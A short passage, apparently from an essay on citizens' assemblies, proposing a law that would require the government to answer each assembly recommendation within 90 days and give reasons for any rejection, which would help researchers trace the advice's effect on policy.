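Congress could make such a commitment without giving up its authority. A law could require the government to answer each of an assembly's recommendations within 90 days and give reasons for any it rejected. Researchers like Aaronson and Moreno could then trace the advice's effect on policy much more easily.
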